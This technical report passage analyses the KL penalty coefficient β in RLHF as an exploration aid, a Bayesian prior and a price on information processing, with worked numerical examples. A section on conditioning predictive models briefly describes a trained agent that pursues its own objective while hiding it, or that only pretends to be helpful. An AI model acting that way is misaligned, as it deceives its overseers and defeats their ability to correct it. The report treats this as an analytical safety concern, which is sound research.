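| Response | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.25 | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (passes) | 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.196 | 0.20 |
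| 2 (passes) | 0.22 | 0.322 | 0.432 | 0.44 |
| 3 (passes) | 0.18 | 0.263 | 0.354 | 0.36 |
| 4 (fails) | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 5 (fails) | 0.25 | 0.134 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.982 | 1 |

Dymetman proves that the convergence also holds in forward KL. The tilted distribution gives each passing response μ times its probability under the filtered model, so KL(p* ‖ τ) is −log μ, or 0.31 nats at β = 1 and 0.018 at β = 0.25. The reverse KL is infinite at every positive β, because the tilted distribution leaves some probability on failing responses. Ordinary language models also give every string some probability, so developers cannot use reverse KL from the filtered model as a training objective. The optimum of the penalised objective reaches the filtered model only in the limit, and a real network trained with a small β can end up far narrower than the filtered model.

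Solving the formula for β gives

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A)/A ).

To reach a 90% pass rate, β should be about 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. Because the same β gives different pass rates with different references, Dymetman recommends thinking in terms of the target pass rate.

### Conditioning a predictor

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) base an AI safety proposal on the idea that training can condition a model. They suppose that a pretrained language model is best understood as a predictor with some internal model of the world and of how events become text in its training data. It outputs the text it predicts. A prompt conditions the predictor on particular words having appeared. Developers often want a less direct condition, such as "text that meets these criteria", and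 they can use a reward to test whether text meets them.

"Conditioning Predictive Models" proposes the RLHF conditioning hypothesis, that RLHF produces a predictor restricted to some condition rather than an agent that pursues reward, and calls it "plausible, but uncertain". If the hypothesis is true, developers can look for a safe condition, such as text by careful human experts, and choose a reward that imposes it. If training has produced an agent instead, changing the condition does not assure safety, because the agent may keep pursuing its own objective and hide this.

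The hypothesis requires the pretrained model to be a predictor and to remain one through training. Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways this could fail. A model that predicts people well must contain some machinery for pursuing goals, and training could repurpose that machinery to choose the model's own outputs. Alternatively, the condition implied by the reward might be so complicated that training more easily finds a simple goal-directed system that works out, as it runs, what will earn reward. They think a KL penalty, or mixing ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, could help with the repurposing problem by forcing the model to remain capable of general prediction.

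Developers would also have to know which condition a reward imposes. The condition is clear if the reward is 1 when a picture contains a cat. A reward for pictures that people find beautiful could correspond to a more beautiful world, one rater's tastes, or an author who wants to flatter that rater. Similarly, training for helpfulness might make the model predict a helpful AI or an AI pretending to be helpful, and both would score well.

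Korbak and colleagues' result concerns the probabilities of responses to training prompts. Two networks could match on all of those for different internal reasons, then behave differently on new prompts. Hubinger and colleagues therefore seem to overstate the case when they write that, if the result held in practice, a KL penalty would be an effective way to make the hypothesis true. In the thesis, Korbak distinguishes the claim that the optimum of the RLHF objective is a conditioned version of the base model from the further claim that policies trained in practice are best seen as conditional models. Hubinger and colleagues do regard the limiting result as only suggestive, and they note that trained models often lose diversity in ways the limit does not predict.

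### What plays the part of the evidence

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) describes probabilistic inference as a way of making sense of uncertain data using Bayes' rule. In RLHF, the data went into fitting the reward model. Developers then divide the reward model's output by a number they choose, β, and call the exponential of the result a likelihood. Two developers with the same reference and the same reward but different values of β get different posteriors, and no observation shows which is right. Levine notes that β can always be absorbed into the reward, but this only moves the arbitrary choice into the reward's scale.

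Some rewards have a natural scale. In Korbak's example, the reward is the log of the probability that a response is inoffensive, so exp(r) is a probability, O = 1 means "this response is inoffensive", and the correct β is 1. Hubinger and colleagues recommend building rewards this way, from people's estimates of the probability that an output has some property. A similar calculation can set β for a checker. If responses that pass are 99 times as likely to be good as responses that fail, then conditioning on being good requires 1/β = log 99, or a β of about 0.22.

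A β below 1 overstates such evidence. Suppose raters give one response a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another 30%. At β = 1 the update multiplies the odds between them by 3. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, as though ten independent raters had each reported the same thing. A reader of Hubinger and colleagues' forum post *Interactions with other approaches* asked whether the weak penalties used in practice amount to updating on a pretend dataset with 50 copies of each example. A β of 0.02 has exactly that effect when the reward is a true log-probability.

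In RLHF, the reference policy that serves as the prior is usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers, so its probabilities describe how an assistant would reply rather than how text in general continues. Hubinger and colleagues think a model can mostly still be seen as a predictor after supervised fine-tuning, since this training resembles more pretraining. They worry more about fine-tuning on a model's own outputs, or on data selected for high scores, because such data no longer reflects any natural process.

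Korbak treats alignment as a series of updates, in which the posterior from one stage of training is the prior for the next. Fine-tuning on examples supplies one piece of evidence about human preferences and RLHF supplies another. This is sound Bayesian practice only when each stage brings new evidence. Rawlik and colleagues deliberately kept the costs the same while using the policy from each round as the prior for the next, and proved that the expected cost falls with every round. For a single response, each round multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so four rounds at β = 1 give the same result as one round at β = 0.25. In the four-response example, D rises from 11% to 99%. A developer who keeps resetting the reference to the current policy without changing the reward gradually removes the influence of the original prior.

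### Luck and random environments

Conditioning on success creates a further problem when the outcome depends partly on chance. Levine shows that the posterior then changes the probabilities of chance events as well as actions. The resulting agent plans as if it had some control over its luck, and it takes large risks for a small chance of a high reward.

Suppose an agent can answer a question from memory, which always gets a reward of 2, or run a script, which gets 5 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The script's average reward is 0.5, so memory is better. The reference policy chooses each option half the time, and β is 1. If we condition on success, the script's value is log(0.9 × exp(0) + 0.1 × exp(5)), or 2.76, and the agent chooses it 68% of the time. In the posterior, the script also works 94% of the time the agent runs it, although its real success rate is 10%.

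Levine's correction holds the environment's probabilities fixed and lets only the policy vary. The objective becomes average reward minus the penalty on the agent's own choices, which is still a lower bound of the same kind. The script's value is now its true average of 0.5, and the agent runs it 18% of the time.

The problem does not arise in single-turn text because nothing outside the model is random once the prompt is given. The next state is just the text so far plus the token the model generated. Prompts vary, but the objective treats each one separately, so the policy cannot do better by shifting probability toward easier prompts. In tool use, by contrast, search results, program output and user replies all depend on things the model does not control.

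Ordinary reinforcement learning handles this correctly because its samples come from the real environment, where the script fails at its true rate. Filtering does not handle it correctly. If a developer collected many attempts, kept each with probability exp(r − 5) and trained a new model to imitate the ones kept, the new model would run the script 68% of the time, because the kept attempts would include the lucky runs and very few of the unlucky ones. For single-turn text, filtering and penalised training lead to the same posterior, as Korbak and colleagues suggest, but with tools they lead to different policies.

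### A stopgap or a principle

Korbak and colleagues' argument also appeared as a forum post, listed in Korbak's *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, where readers disagreed about whether staying close to web text matters in itself. One commenter called it "more of a hack" and argued that the best action is not random, so a policy should usually converge on the response that looks best given its beliefs. If a developer wants ten different attempts at a problem, the commenter suggested rewarding a solution given that the earlier attempts failed, and considered resemblance to web text an odd way to get variety. The commenter still saw practical value in the penalty because it keeps the policy exploring and slows change enough for the reward model to keep up.

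Another commenter added that a well-tuned algorithm that limits the size of each update can often work without the penalty, at least while training changes the policy only a little.

A commenter on the other side replied that the need for the penalty depends on how good feedback can become. If people will eventually be able to reward truthfulness accurately, the penalty can be treated as temporary. The commenter doubted this, and so wanted to keep the policy near existing data to prevent it from exploiting errors in bad feedback. If the aim is a model that predicts the world well, staying close to the data is itself the aim.

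Korbak makes a related argument in the thesis. Developers will never be certain that they have the right reward function, while human text carries much implicit information about what people value. Staying close to human text might also keep a model's behaviour understandable and rule out actions that no person would consider. Another reply in the forum argued in Bayesian terms that nobody should trust a reward model blindly, and that the reward model's task is easier if it only has to work on text resembling web text.

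These are good reasons to use some prior, but they do not show that it should be the frequency of text, because how often people write something is different from how likely it is to be good. Suppose that in the four-response example A is a popular misconception and D is the correct answer, which people rarely give. At β = 1 the posterior still favours the misconception three to one, even though D has a much higher reward. That might accurately describe what people write when they write well, but a model that answered the question this way would be wrong most of the time. A smaller β would fix this case, but the policy would then rely more on the reward model everywhere else.

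Participants in the forum exchange eventually disagreed about what a language model is for. A defender of the Bayesian view conceded that closeness to the original distribution may have only instrumental value for a decision-maker, but suggested that it could be valuable in itself for a conversational source of knowledge. A critic answered that if variety matters, it should be an explicit part of the objective. Korbak and colleagues argue that the whole distribution is useful even when the user needs only one answer. Developers can use it to measure how uncertain the model is, and methods that draw and compare many samples can do better than choosing the single most probable output, which is often poor.

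## The penalty as a price on information processing

Theories of bounded rationality study decision-makers with limited time, energy or computing power. In these theories, the reference is how the decision-maker would act without thinking, and choosing better takes work. The KL divergence measures that work, and β is its price per nat. Staying close to the reference is valuable only because it saves work.

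Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, derive this account from first principles. In their opening example, an antelope fleeing a predator would probably die before it finished comparing every possible escape route. Standard decision theory assumes that agents always find the best option, so it leaves out the time and effort needed to find it.

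### Three axioms for the cost of a decision

For Ortega and Braun, deciding means narrowing down possibilities. Suppose a decision-maker has already narrowed them to a set B, and now narrows them further to the members of B that also belong to A. Three axioms describe the cost of this step:

1. The cost depends only on the probability of A given B.
2. Costs add up, so narrowing in two steps costs as much in total as narrowing in one.
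3. The lower the probability, the higher the cost.

Write f(p) for the cost of narrowing to a part that has probability p. Narrowing first to a part with probability p, and then to a fraction q of that part, leaves pq of the original. The second axiom therefore requires f(pq) = f(p) + f(q). If halving the possibilities costs one unit, then cutting them to a quarter costs two and cutting them to an eighth costs three. The third axiom excludes erratic behaviour between these points, and the only functions left are

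f(p) = −β log p,

with β a positive constant. In the four-response example, D has a reference probability of 0.01, so narrowing to D costs β log 100, or 4.61β. A decision-maker could also narrow to C or D first, at a cost of 2.30β, and then choose D from the pair for another 2.30β.

The axioms do not determine β. Ortega and Braun explain it with a physical analogy. Pushing a single gas molecule into a fraction p of its box with a piston, at constant temperature, takes work proportional to −log p. Turning a coin, a door or a train to face one way involves the same amount of information if p is the same, but turning the train takes far more work than moving the molecule. On this account, β is a property of the device that does the processing.

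A policy usually shifts probabilities instead of excluding responses. Ortega and Braun treat a decision as a change from an initial policy ρ to a final policy π, with an added penalty of β log(π(y)/ρ(y)) for response y. Averaging this penalty over the final policy's responses gives β KL(π ‖ ρ). When the change only excludes responses, this agrees with the axioms, because every surviving response becomes 1/p times as likely and the KL is therefore −log p, as it was for the filtered model.

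Additivity is the assumption that singles out KL. In *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, Gottwald and Braun (2019) begin with a weaker requirement, that a measure of effort must rise whenever a policy becomes more uneven relative to the reference. Many measures, including squared distance, satisfy this requirement, but they prove that only multiples of KL are also additive. Under a large family of the alternatives, deciding all at once takes at least as much effort as deciding in stages, so splitting up a decision can reduce the total effort.

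Finding one item among 1,024 by checking them in turn takes about 500 checks on average. If the list is sorted, a searcher can compare the target with the midpoint, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 10 comparisons. The KL for picking one of 1,024 equally likely options is exactly 10 bits, or about 6.93 nats. Gottwald and Braun suggest that KL may be the minimum amount of processing that even the best strategy requires. If so, KL is a poor guide to how much processing a particular search takes, which could be many times more.

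### Between free thinking and no thinking

The penalised objective J is the average reward minus this penalty. Ortega and Braun call it a difference in free energy, after the thermodynamic quantity that measures how much of a system's energy can do useful work. Their 2012 paper writes β for the reciprocal of the price, so a large β there means a low price on information processing. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* uses α for the price itself, which this report calls β.

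As β approaches 0, thinking becomes free and the agent always picks the response with the highest reward. As β grows without limit, the agent cannot afford to think at all and follows its default, the reference. (A negative β selects the worst response, which is how Ortega and Braun represent a hostile environment.)

The optimal value, β log Z, lies between the average reward under the reference and the highest reward available. Ortega and Braun interpret it as a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed reward that the agent would value as much as the opportunity to choose. In the four-response example, it approaches 3 as β approaches 0, equals 0.62 at β = 1, and approaches 0.42 as β grows without bound.

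Ortega and Braun also allow a different price at each step of a sequence, for an agent that devotes more resources to some choices than to others. The modified penalty of Vassoyan and colleagues, which nearly disappears at tokens where the pretrained model is uncertain, is an example. Lowering the price at one step while leaving the rewards alone changes the optimal policy. Keeping the same policy when the price falls from a to b requires subtracting (a − b) log(π/ρ) from the reward.

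### Todorov's control cost

Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, arrives at the same penalty from control theory. He calls the random behaviour of an uncontrolled system its passive dynamics. The controller may change the system's transition probabilities, but incurs a penalty equal to their KL divergence from the passive dynamics.

In his simplest example, the passive system is a fair coin, with a cost of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The controller can bias the coin. Leaving it fair gives an average cost of 0.5, while forcing tails every time gives a control cost of log 2, or 0.69. The best policy gives heads 27% of the time, for a total cost of 0.38.

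The penalty can represent a physical quantity such as energy. Todorov shows that for continuous motion with random disturbances, the KL becomes the square of the control signal divided by twice the variance of the noise, multiplied by the duration. Engineers already used a quadratic penalty like this for energy. Todorov also chose the KL for a mathematical reason, which is that it makes the equation for the best actions linear. On a map of 190,914 internet routers, his method approximated the shortest path lengths about five times faster than dynamic programming, the standard technique.

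Todorov acknowledges that his formulation ties the penalty on control to the amount of noise, so it penalizes control more heavily when the noise is small. The KL penalty on a language model behaves similarly. Raising a token's probability to one half adds 0.51 nats of KL divergence if the reference gives it 10%, but 2.76 nats if the reference gives it 0.1%. The divergence is larger in the second case whether the reference's low probability reflects facts or only habits of phrasing in its training data.

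*Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* keeps Todorov's cost but measures it from a default policy, with a coefficient in units of reward. This is closer to preference optimization, where the reference describes how an earlier model writes rather than disturbances in the outside world. Ortega and Braun draw the same distinction. In their account, an agent can act randomly in a completely predictable environment because it did not deliberate long enough to be sure of the best action.

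### The cheapest default

So far the default has been given in advance, but researchers who start from communication theory derive the best one. They build on rate–distortion theory, which concerns how many bits are needed to describe a signal when some error is acceptable. Tishby and Polani apply it to behaviour in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*. The situation takes the place of the signal, and lost reward takes the place of error. The bits measure how much the agent's actions depend on its situation, so an agent that acts the same way in every situation uses none.

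This measure, the mutual information between situations and actions, equals the average KL divergence of the agent's policy in each situation from its average policy across situations. Write πₛ for the policy in situation s and π̄ for the average. For any default ρ that does not depend on the situation,

average of KL(πₛ ‖ ρ) = average of KL(πₛ ‖ π̄) + KL(π̄ ‖ ρ).

The last term is zero when ρ = π̄ and positive otherwise, so the default that minimizes the average KL divergence is the agent's own average behaviour. Suppose two situations are equally common, and the agent gives a certain response 90% of the time in one and 10% of the time in the other. The average KL divergence is 0.37 nats if the default is the 50–50 average, and 0.88 nats if the default gives the response 90% of the time in both situations.

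Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, reach the same default in an economic model. A traveller chooses between a train with a known journey time and two buses that could be fast or slow. The traveller can first check a timetable or ask other passengers, but attention has a cost proportional to mutual information. Matějka and McKay motivate this cost by imagining a fixed charge for every yes-or-no question. They prove that the traveller's optimal choice probabilities are the average probabilities multiplied by exp(payoff/β) and rescaled. This is the tilted distribution, with the traveller's average policy as the reference.

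The best default can be more concentrated than the mix of requests it serves. Suppose 80% of requests are of one kind and 20% are of another, and each kind has its own correct response, worth 1, while the wrong response is worth 0. With β = 0.5, the best default gives the common response 89% of the time, and the agent then answers the rare request correctly only 47% of the time. If the common kind makes up more than 88% of requests, the agent gives the common response to every request.

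In language models, the reference policy also conditions on the prompt, so adapting an answer to the prompt does not in itself add to the KL penalty. The average in this result therefore has to run over something the prompt leaves open, such as which of several rewards the developer cares about. An average over all prompts would be useless as a reference because it would mix recipes with legal advice. A developer who trains separate policies for lawyers, children and customer support would minimise the total KL by using a reference that mixes the three policies' answers to each prompt. The usual reference, the model at the start of training, matches this mixture only by coincidence.

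With a single reward and a single policy, the average is the policy itself. If the reference is updated to match the policy, the KL is always zero and the objective reduces to plain reward maximisation. Similarly, if Matějka and McKay's agent already knows every payoff, it has nothing to learn and takes the best option. The rate–distortion argument therefore supports penalising departures from a default only when the default has to serve several purposes, and gives no reason to keep a single policy near an old model.

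This view helps explain why the default should not be uniform. In *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs*, Evans and Prokopenko (2021) retell a classic puzzle about a commuter who is indifferent between a car and a blue bus. With a uniform default, adding a red bus that is otherwise identical to the blue one lowers the chance of taking the car from one half to one third for no good reason. A default of one half for the car and one quarter for each bus keeps that chance at one half.

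People can word the same answer in many ways, so language is full of such duplicates. An entropy bonus, which amounts to a uniform default, favours answers with more wordings. The KL penalty avoids this bias if the reference divides each answer's probability among its wordings.

Evans and Prokopenko's own model, which they test on Australian housing data, instead uses past decisions as the default, or prior, for the next ones. The KL penalizes acquiring information beyond that prior. Korbak's series of updates uses a language model's reference in the same way.

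### KL as search effort

Ortega and Braun compare a decision to drawing numbered balls from an urn, with replacement, and keeping the highest number. More draws raise that number on average, but each additional draw helps less. In their illustration, the balls are numbered from 1 to 10, and they subtract 0.02 from the highest number for each draw. The result peaks at about 35 draws.

The equivalent for language models is best-of-n sampling: draw n responses from the reference, score them all, and return the one with the highest score. To find its KL from the reference, give each response a rank u, the fraction of reference samples that score below it. For a single reference sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has a rank below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore n uⁿ⁻¹, against a density of 1 for the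 reference, and the KL is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹). Under this density the average of log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is about 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Reaching 10 nats, the figure for Ziegler and colleagues' cheerful continuations, would take about 60,000 samples per continuation.

The formula is exact when no two responses have the same score, and an upper limit when ties are possible. In the four-response example, best-of-4 sampling has a KL of only 0.48 and an average reward of 0.95. The tilted distribution with the same KL (at a β of about 0.82) has an average reward of 1.08. Best-of-n sampling therefore achieves a good reward for a given KL, but not always the highest possible.

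Best-of-n sampling produces exactly the tilted distribution when the reward is log u and 1/β is n − 1, because uⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) log u). Ortega and Braun also prove that, for a finite set of options, the two distributions become almost identical as n and 1/β increase together. This result is limited, because both distributions end up putting nearly all their probability on the single best option, and they can still differ noticeably at moderate values of n.

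In a later paper with Dyer, Kim and Tishby (2015), the same theorists define the cost as the logarithm of the expected number of samples. For the filtering described in the previous section, which keeps each response with its probability of being optimal, this number is N = exp(r*/β)/Z, where r* is the highest possible reward. A little algebra gives

log N = KL(τ ‖ ρ) + (r* − average reward under τ)/β.

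For the four-response example at β = 1, N is 10.8. Its logarithm, 2.38, is the sum of 0.27 nats of KL and 2.11 nats from the second term. At β = 0.25, N is about 99, and nearly all of its logarithm is KL. Because the second term is never negative, this method needs at least exp(KL) draws on average, and sometimes many more.

The penalty thus grows with the logarithm of the number of samples searched, while the computation needed to run the search grows in proportion to that number. Going from the best of 100 to the best of 1,000 adds 2.3 nats but takes ten times as much computation. The best point to stop searching will therefore usually depend on whether the fixed penalty applies to each nat or to each sample.

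Taking the logarithm of the number of draws gives a quantity that adds across independent features. Suppose a response needs two independent features, each of which the reference produces once in 100 tries. Finding both together takes 10,000 draws on average, and log 10,000 is twice log 100. But searching for each feature separately, if that were possible, would take only about 200 draws, so even the number of draws depends on the search method.

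### What a trained network pays for

A trained model does not search in this way when it answers. The policy and the reference normally have the same architecture, so each token takes the same amount of computation from either. A policy 10 nats from its reference therefore takes no more computation to run, unless its answers are longer.

Saving energy does not justify the penalty in practice, because raising β would not noticeably reduce energy use. At room temperature, the minimum work for 10 nats is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, and a processor drawing 300 watts uses roughly 7 × 10²¹ times that amount every second.

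Some agents do use resources to process information whenever they act. Tishby and Polani mention simple organisms and minimal robots that cannot support much bandwidth. *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) treats a task's information rate as a minimum processing speed that the agent's "brain" must exceed. A system that uses best-of-n sampling also has to generate n samples for every prompt. In preference optimization, by contrast, developers choose the network's size beforehand, and the policy takes up the same amount of memory whether it stays close to the reference or moves far from it.

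The penalty is hard to interpret as a price on training computation. Moving further from the reference usually takes more updates, but the developer runs those updates only once, however many prompts the model later answers. KL is also a poor measure of the computation involved. In Ziegler and colleagues' longer runs, for example, the extra computation produced more reward at the same KL.

A defender of this reading could answer that KL measures selection that training has already applied. The network has stored the results of a search, so it can immediately produce what would otherwise take thousands of draws from the reference. This makes KL useful for comparing methods. For example, a policy trained to 3.6 nats has undergone about as much selection as picking the best of 100 samples. But the stored-search account does not explain why anyone should subtract KL from the reward. If the search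 is over, the computation it used can't be recovered, and a rational decision-maker would simply use the result.

Ortega and Braun face a related difficulty in their own theory. An agent with limited resources that had to work out the best compromise between reward and effort would have a harder problem to solve than an agent with no limits. The economist Herbert Simon argued that real decision-makers instead settle for an option that is good enough. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent does not reason about its limits. It searches until its resources run out, and an outside observer can describe the result as a compromise. Their paper with Dyer and colleagues likewise treats interrupted deliberation as looking, from outside, like maximising reward minus cost.

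Preference optimization reverses this arrangement, because developers explicitly calculate the penalty and include it in the training objective. If they instead trained without a penalty and stopped early, the run would match Ortega and Braun's agent more closely, because its resources would run out. However, the resulting policy need not resemble the tilted distribution.

A better defence is that KL is a proxy for harm outside the model. People have to check unfamiliar output, users rely on familiar behaviour, and stronger selection may exploit more of the reward model's mistakes. The reward leaves out this harm, so it makes sense to subtract something for it. On this view, β is an estimate of the harm done by each additional nat, and it doesn't matter that the network needs no more compute than before.

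This also works when the harm is not proportional to KL. Matějka and McKay point out that, for any one problem, only the marginal cost of information at the optimum matters. If each additional nat of KL does more harm than the one before, the best policy is still a tilted distribution, with β equal to the harm from the last nat. A fixed limit on KL also leads to a tilted distribution, because some value of β gives an optimal policy whose KL equals the limit.

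A more serious problem is that changes with the same KL can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose the reference begins 1% of its answers with "Certainly". A policy that always does so adds 4.6 nats of KL, though the change hardly matters. If the reference drops the word "not" from a safety warning 10% of the time, a policy that always drops it adds only 2.3 nats. Because β scales both penalties equally, no choice of β can make the penalty larger for the more harmful change. A developer who knows about the dropped "not" should penalise it directly in the reward, and leave the KL term to cover harms that nobody has identified.

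This defence also changes which reference is best. The average policy is the default that minimises the penalty for an agent penalised for processing information, but a small penalty is no advantage if it is supposed to reflect a risk. A more suitable reference would be a model whose behaviour people have already examined and found acceptable. If the reference followed the policy, the penalty for each small step would be small even after the policy had moved far from anything people had checked.

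## What the coefficient controls, and where the three readings disagree

The penalty can be read as an aid to exploration, a prior or a price. With the same reference ρ, reward r and coefficient β, all three readings give the same optimal policy, the tilted distribution ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z, so inspecting a perfectly trained model would not show which reading is right. Developers who hold different readings disagree about which reference, reward and β to use, and about what to do during training.

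| | Aid to exploration | Bayesian prior | Price on information processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reference | Any broad policy that gives good responses a fair chance | The model that best expresses what developers believed before seeing the reward | The default with the lowest average cost across its uses or, if KL stands for outside harm, a model whose behaviour people have checked |
| What fixes β | Whichever value finds good responses fastest | The strength of the evidence (β = 1 if the reward is a true log-probability) | The cost or harm of one more nat, in units of reward |
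| Late in training | Lower β to zero | Keep β unless the evidence improves | Keep β unless a nat becomes less costly |
| Possible replacements | Anything else that keeps samples varied | Any other way of sampling from the same posterior | A cap on KL, or direct penalties for known harms |

Suppose the reward model improves halfway through a run because developers have collected more comparisons. On the Bayesian reading, this is a good reason to lower β. On the exploration reading, the improvement is irrelevant, because β should depend on whether the policy still tries new responses. On the price reading, β should fall only if the better reward model makes each nat of movement less harmful, which it might.

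Some published reasons for dropping the KL penalty fit none of the three readings. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), for instance, reports training without a reference model because two models did not fit in the memory of two H100 processors.

### Temperature, exchange rate and budget

In statistical physics, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy/temperature). In the tilted distribution, β corresponds to temperature and reward to negative energy. When β is high, differences in reward hardly affect the policy.

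β differs from the sampling temperature that users set when they generate text. A high sampling temperature pushes a model toward uniform probabilities, while a high β pushes it toward the reference. In the four-response example, halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises D, the rare response with the highest reward, from 11% to 54%. If each response is a single token, sampling the β = 1 policy at a temperature of 0.5 instead squares the four probabilities and rescales them, which lowers D from 11% to 4% and raises B from 44% to 59%.

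β is also an exchange rate between reward and nats. To become k times as likely relative to another response as it was under the reference, a response needs a reward advantage of β log k. With Ziegler and colleagues' rewards, which had a variance of 1, a tenfold increase takes an advantage of 0.23 standard deviations at β = 0.1 and 0.07 at β = 0.03.

Finally, β is the Lagrange multiplier on a KL budget. When a developer fixes the budget instead of β, the β of the resulting tilted distribution equals the rate at which average reward increases per nat of additional budget. In the four-response example, a budget of 1 nat corresponds to a β of about 0.64 and an average reward of 1.45. Increasing the budget by 0.1 nat would raise the average reward by about 0.06.

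A KL budget has one practical advantage over a fixed β. If the rewards double, a fixed budget gives the same policy as before because the corresponding β doubles too, whereas with a fixed β the policy moves further from the reference.

### When a rare response overtakes a common one

Suppose response 2 has a higher reward than response 1 but is rarer under the reference. In the log-odds identity from the first section, setting the left side to zero gives the β at which the two are equally likely:

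β* = ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) / log( ρ(y₁)/ρ(y₂) ).

Below this value, the better response is more likely. D has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 1, and the reference gives B 30 times as often as D, so D becomes more likely than B when β falls below 2/log 30, or about 0.59. B becomes more likely than A below 1/log 2, or about 1.44. The most likely response is therefore A when β is above 1.44, B when it is between 0.59 and 1.44, and D when it is below 0.59.

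GX-Chen and colleagues check the formula in a simulation with two good responses. The formula predicts that the optimal policy's preference will switch at β = 0.132, and in the simulation it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

Because the reference probability enters through a logarithm, rarity has only a modest effect. If D were ten times rarer, with a reference probability of 0.001, it would still overtake B at a β of about 0.35. Changing the reference's sharpness can matter as much. Ziegler and colleagues built a sampling temperature into their reference, 0.5 for news articles and 0.7 for Reddit posts. When the choice is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 doubles every log-ratio, which halves the β at which a rarer token wins.

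### Pass rates

For a pass/fail reward, the earlier formula for the optimal policy's pass rate is simplest in log-odds:

log-odds of passing = reference log-odds + 1/β.

Raising a pass rate from 10% to 90% adds 4.39 to the log-odds, so it needs a β of about 0.23. Dymetman also gives the optimal policy's KL, which depends only on the two pass rates. Here the KL is 1.76 nats, so the penalty at this β is 0.40, half of the 0.80 gained in reward.

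A 99% pass rate needs a β of about 0.15, and 99.9% needs about 0.11. The KL cannot exceed log 10 (2.30 nats), the KL of the filtered model. Lowering β below about 0.1 therefore gains little. At β = 0.01, the optimal policy would pass half the time even if the reference passed only once in 10⁴³ attempts.

A smaller β can still make a difference during training, because a run takes time to approach its optimum. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models this using the log-odds of good versus bad answers, which the penalty pulls back toward their reference value at a speed of β times the distance already moved. If the reward pushes the log-odds up by one unit per unit of time, the two forces balance at a distance of 1/β, as the formula requires.

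In the same model, a larger β slows learning more. Going from 10% to 90% takes 4.39 units of time with no penalty, 4.49 at β = 0.01, 5.8 at β = 0.1 and 10.6 at β = 0.2. At β = 0.23, the policy takes extremely long to reach 90%. In this simplified setting, a β of 0.01 or less barely slows this rise.

### The scale of the reward

Only the ratio of reward to β affects the optimum, so a published β means little without the reward's scale. This problem arises in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which uses the change that reinforcement learning made in one model as a reward for training another. The log-ratio between a trained model and its reference equals r/β minus a constant, so, as the paper points out, the two models don't determine r and β separately. A coefficient that suits one pair of models may not suit the next, so the method adjusts the second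 model's coefficient during training.

Learned rewards have a natural unit at first, because a gap in reward under the Bradley–Terry model is the log-odds of people's preference. This unit depends on the labelers as well as on the responses. Suppose people really prefer one response 90% of the time, a reward gap of 2.20, but labelers record the wrong choice a quarter of the time. The data will show a 70% preference, and the fitted gap will be 0.85. Because of these labeling errors, the same β constrains the policy 2.6 times as strongly. Rescaling rewards to a variance of 1 removes the unit.

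GRPO changes the reward scale from prompt to prompt. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and, in its standard form, divides by the group's standard deviation. For a 0/1 reward and a pass rate of p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so the gap between passing and failing becomes 2 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. If the penalty sits outside this normalisation, a β of 0.001 has the same effect as a β of 0.0005 with unnormalised rewards when p is 50%, and about 0.0001 when p is 1%. This effective β also changes as the policy improves, because p changes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version that only subtracts the average, which avoids this variation.

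### The length of the response

Because KL adds up over tokens, the same β can penalize longer responses more. At β = 0.03, the 10 nats of KL in Ziegler and colleagues' 24-token continuations would subtract 0.3 from the reward. The same KL per token over 1,000 tokens would subtract 12.5.

In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual algorithm in early RLHF, the KL penalty counts as a negative reward at every token, so a longer response can accumulate a larger total penalty. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this can discourage long reasoning. GRPO instead puts the penalty directly in the loss. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a study of machine translation with GRPO, still found that responses tended to lengthen when it removed the penalty, but much of the gain in translation quality came before responses lengthened.

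The exact optimum has no bias against length, since two responses with equal rewards keep their reference proportions regardless of length. The bias comes from policy drift that the reward does not require. If the reference passes 10% of the time, the filtered model has a KL of 2.3 nats, even when every answer is 10,000 tokens long. A policy that has drifted by 0.1 nats per token has a KL of 1,000 nats over the same length. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.0023 for the filtered model and 1 for the drifting policy, which equals the full reward for a correct answer. Even a coefficient this small can therefore restrain unnecessary drift in long answers.

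Averaging the penalty over tokens, as *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) recommends, reduces the effect of length. If every response has L tokens, an averaged penalty with coefficient β equals a summed one with coefficient β/L. For 1,000-token responses, an averaged coefficient of 0.01 is equivalent to a summed coefficient of 0.00001. When lengths vary, averaging penalises a nat in a long response less than a nat in a short one, and the tilted distribution is no longer the exact optimum.

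### How developers set β

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs. The optimum for a given β has only one KL, so at least some of those runs must have stopped short of the optimum. To make runs comparable, they sometimes set a target KL and let β vary. After each update they computed the relative error, (KL − target)/target, limited it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 plus a tenth of the result. β could therefore change by at most 2% per update, so doubling it took at least 35 updates.

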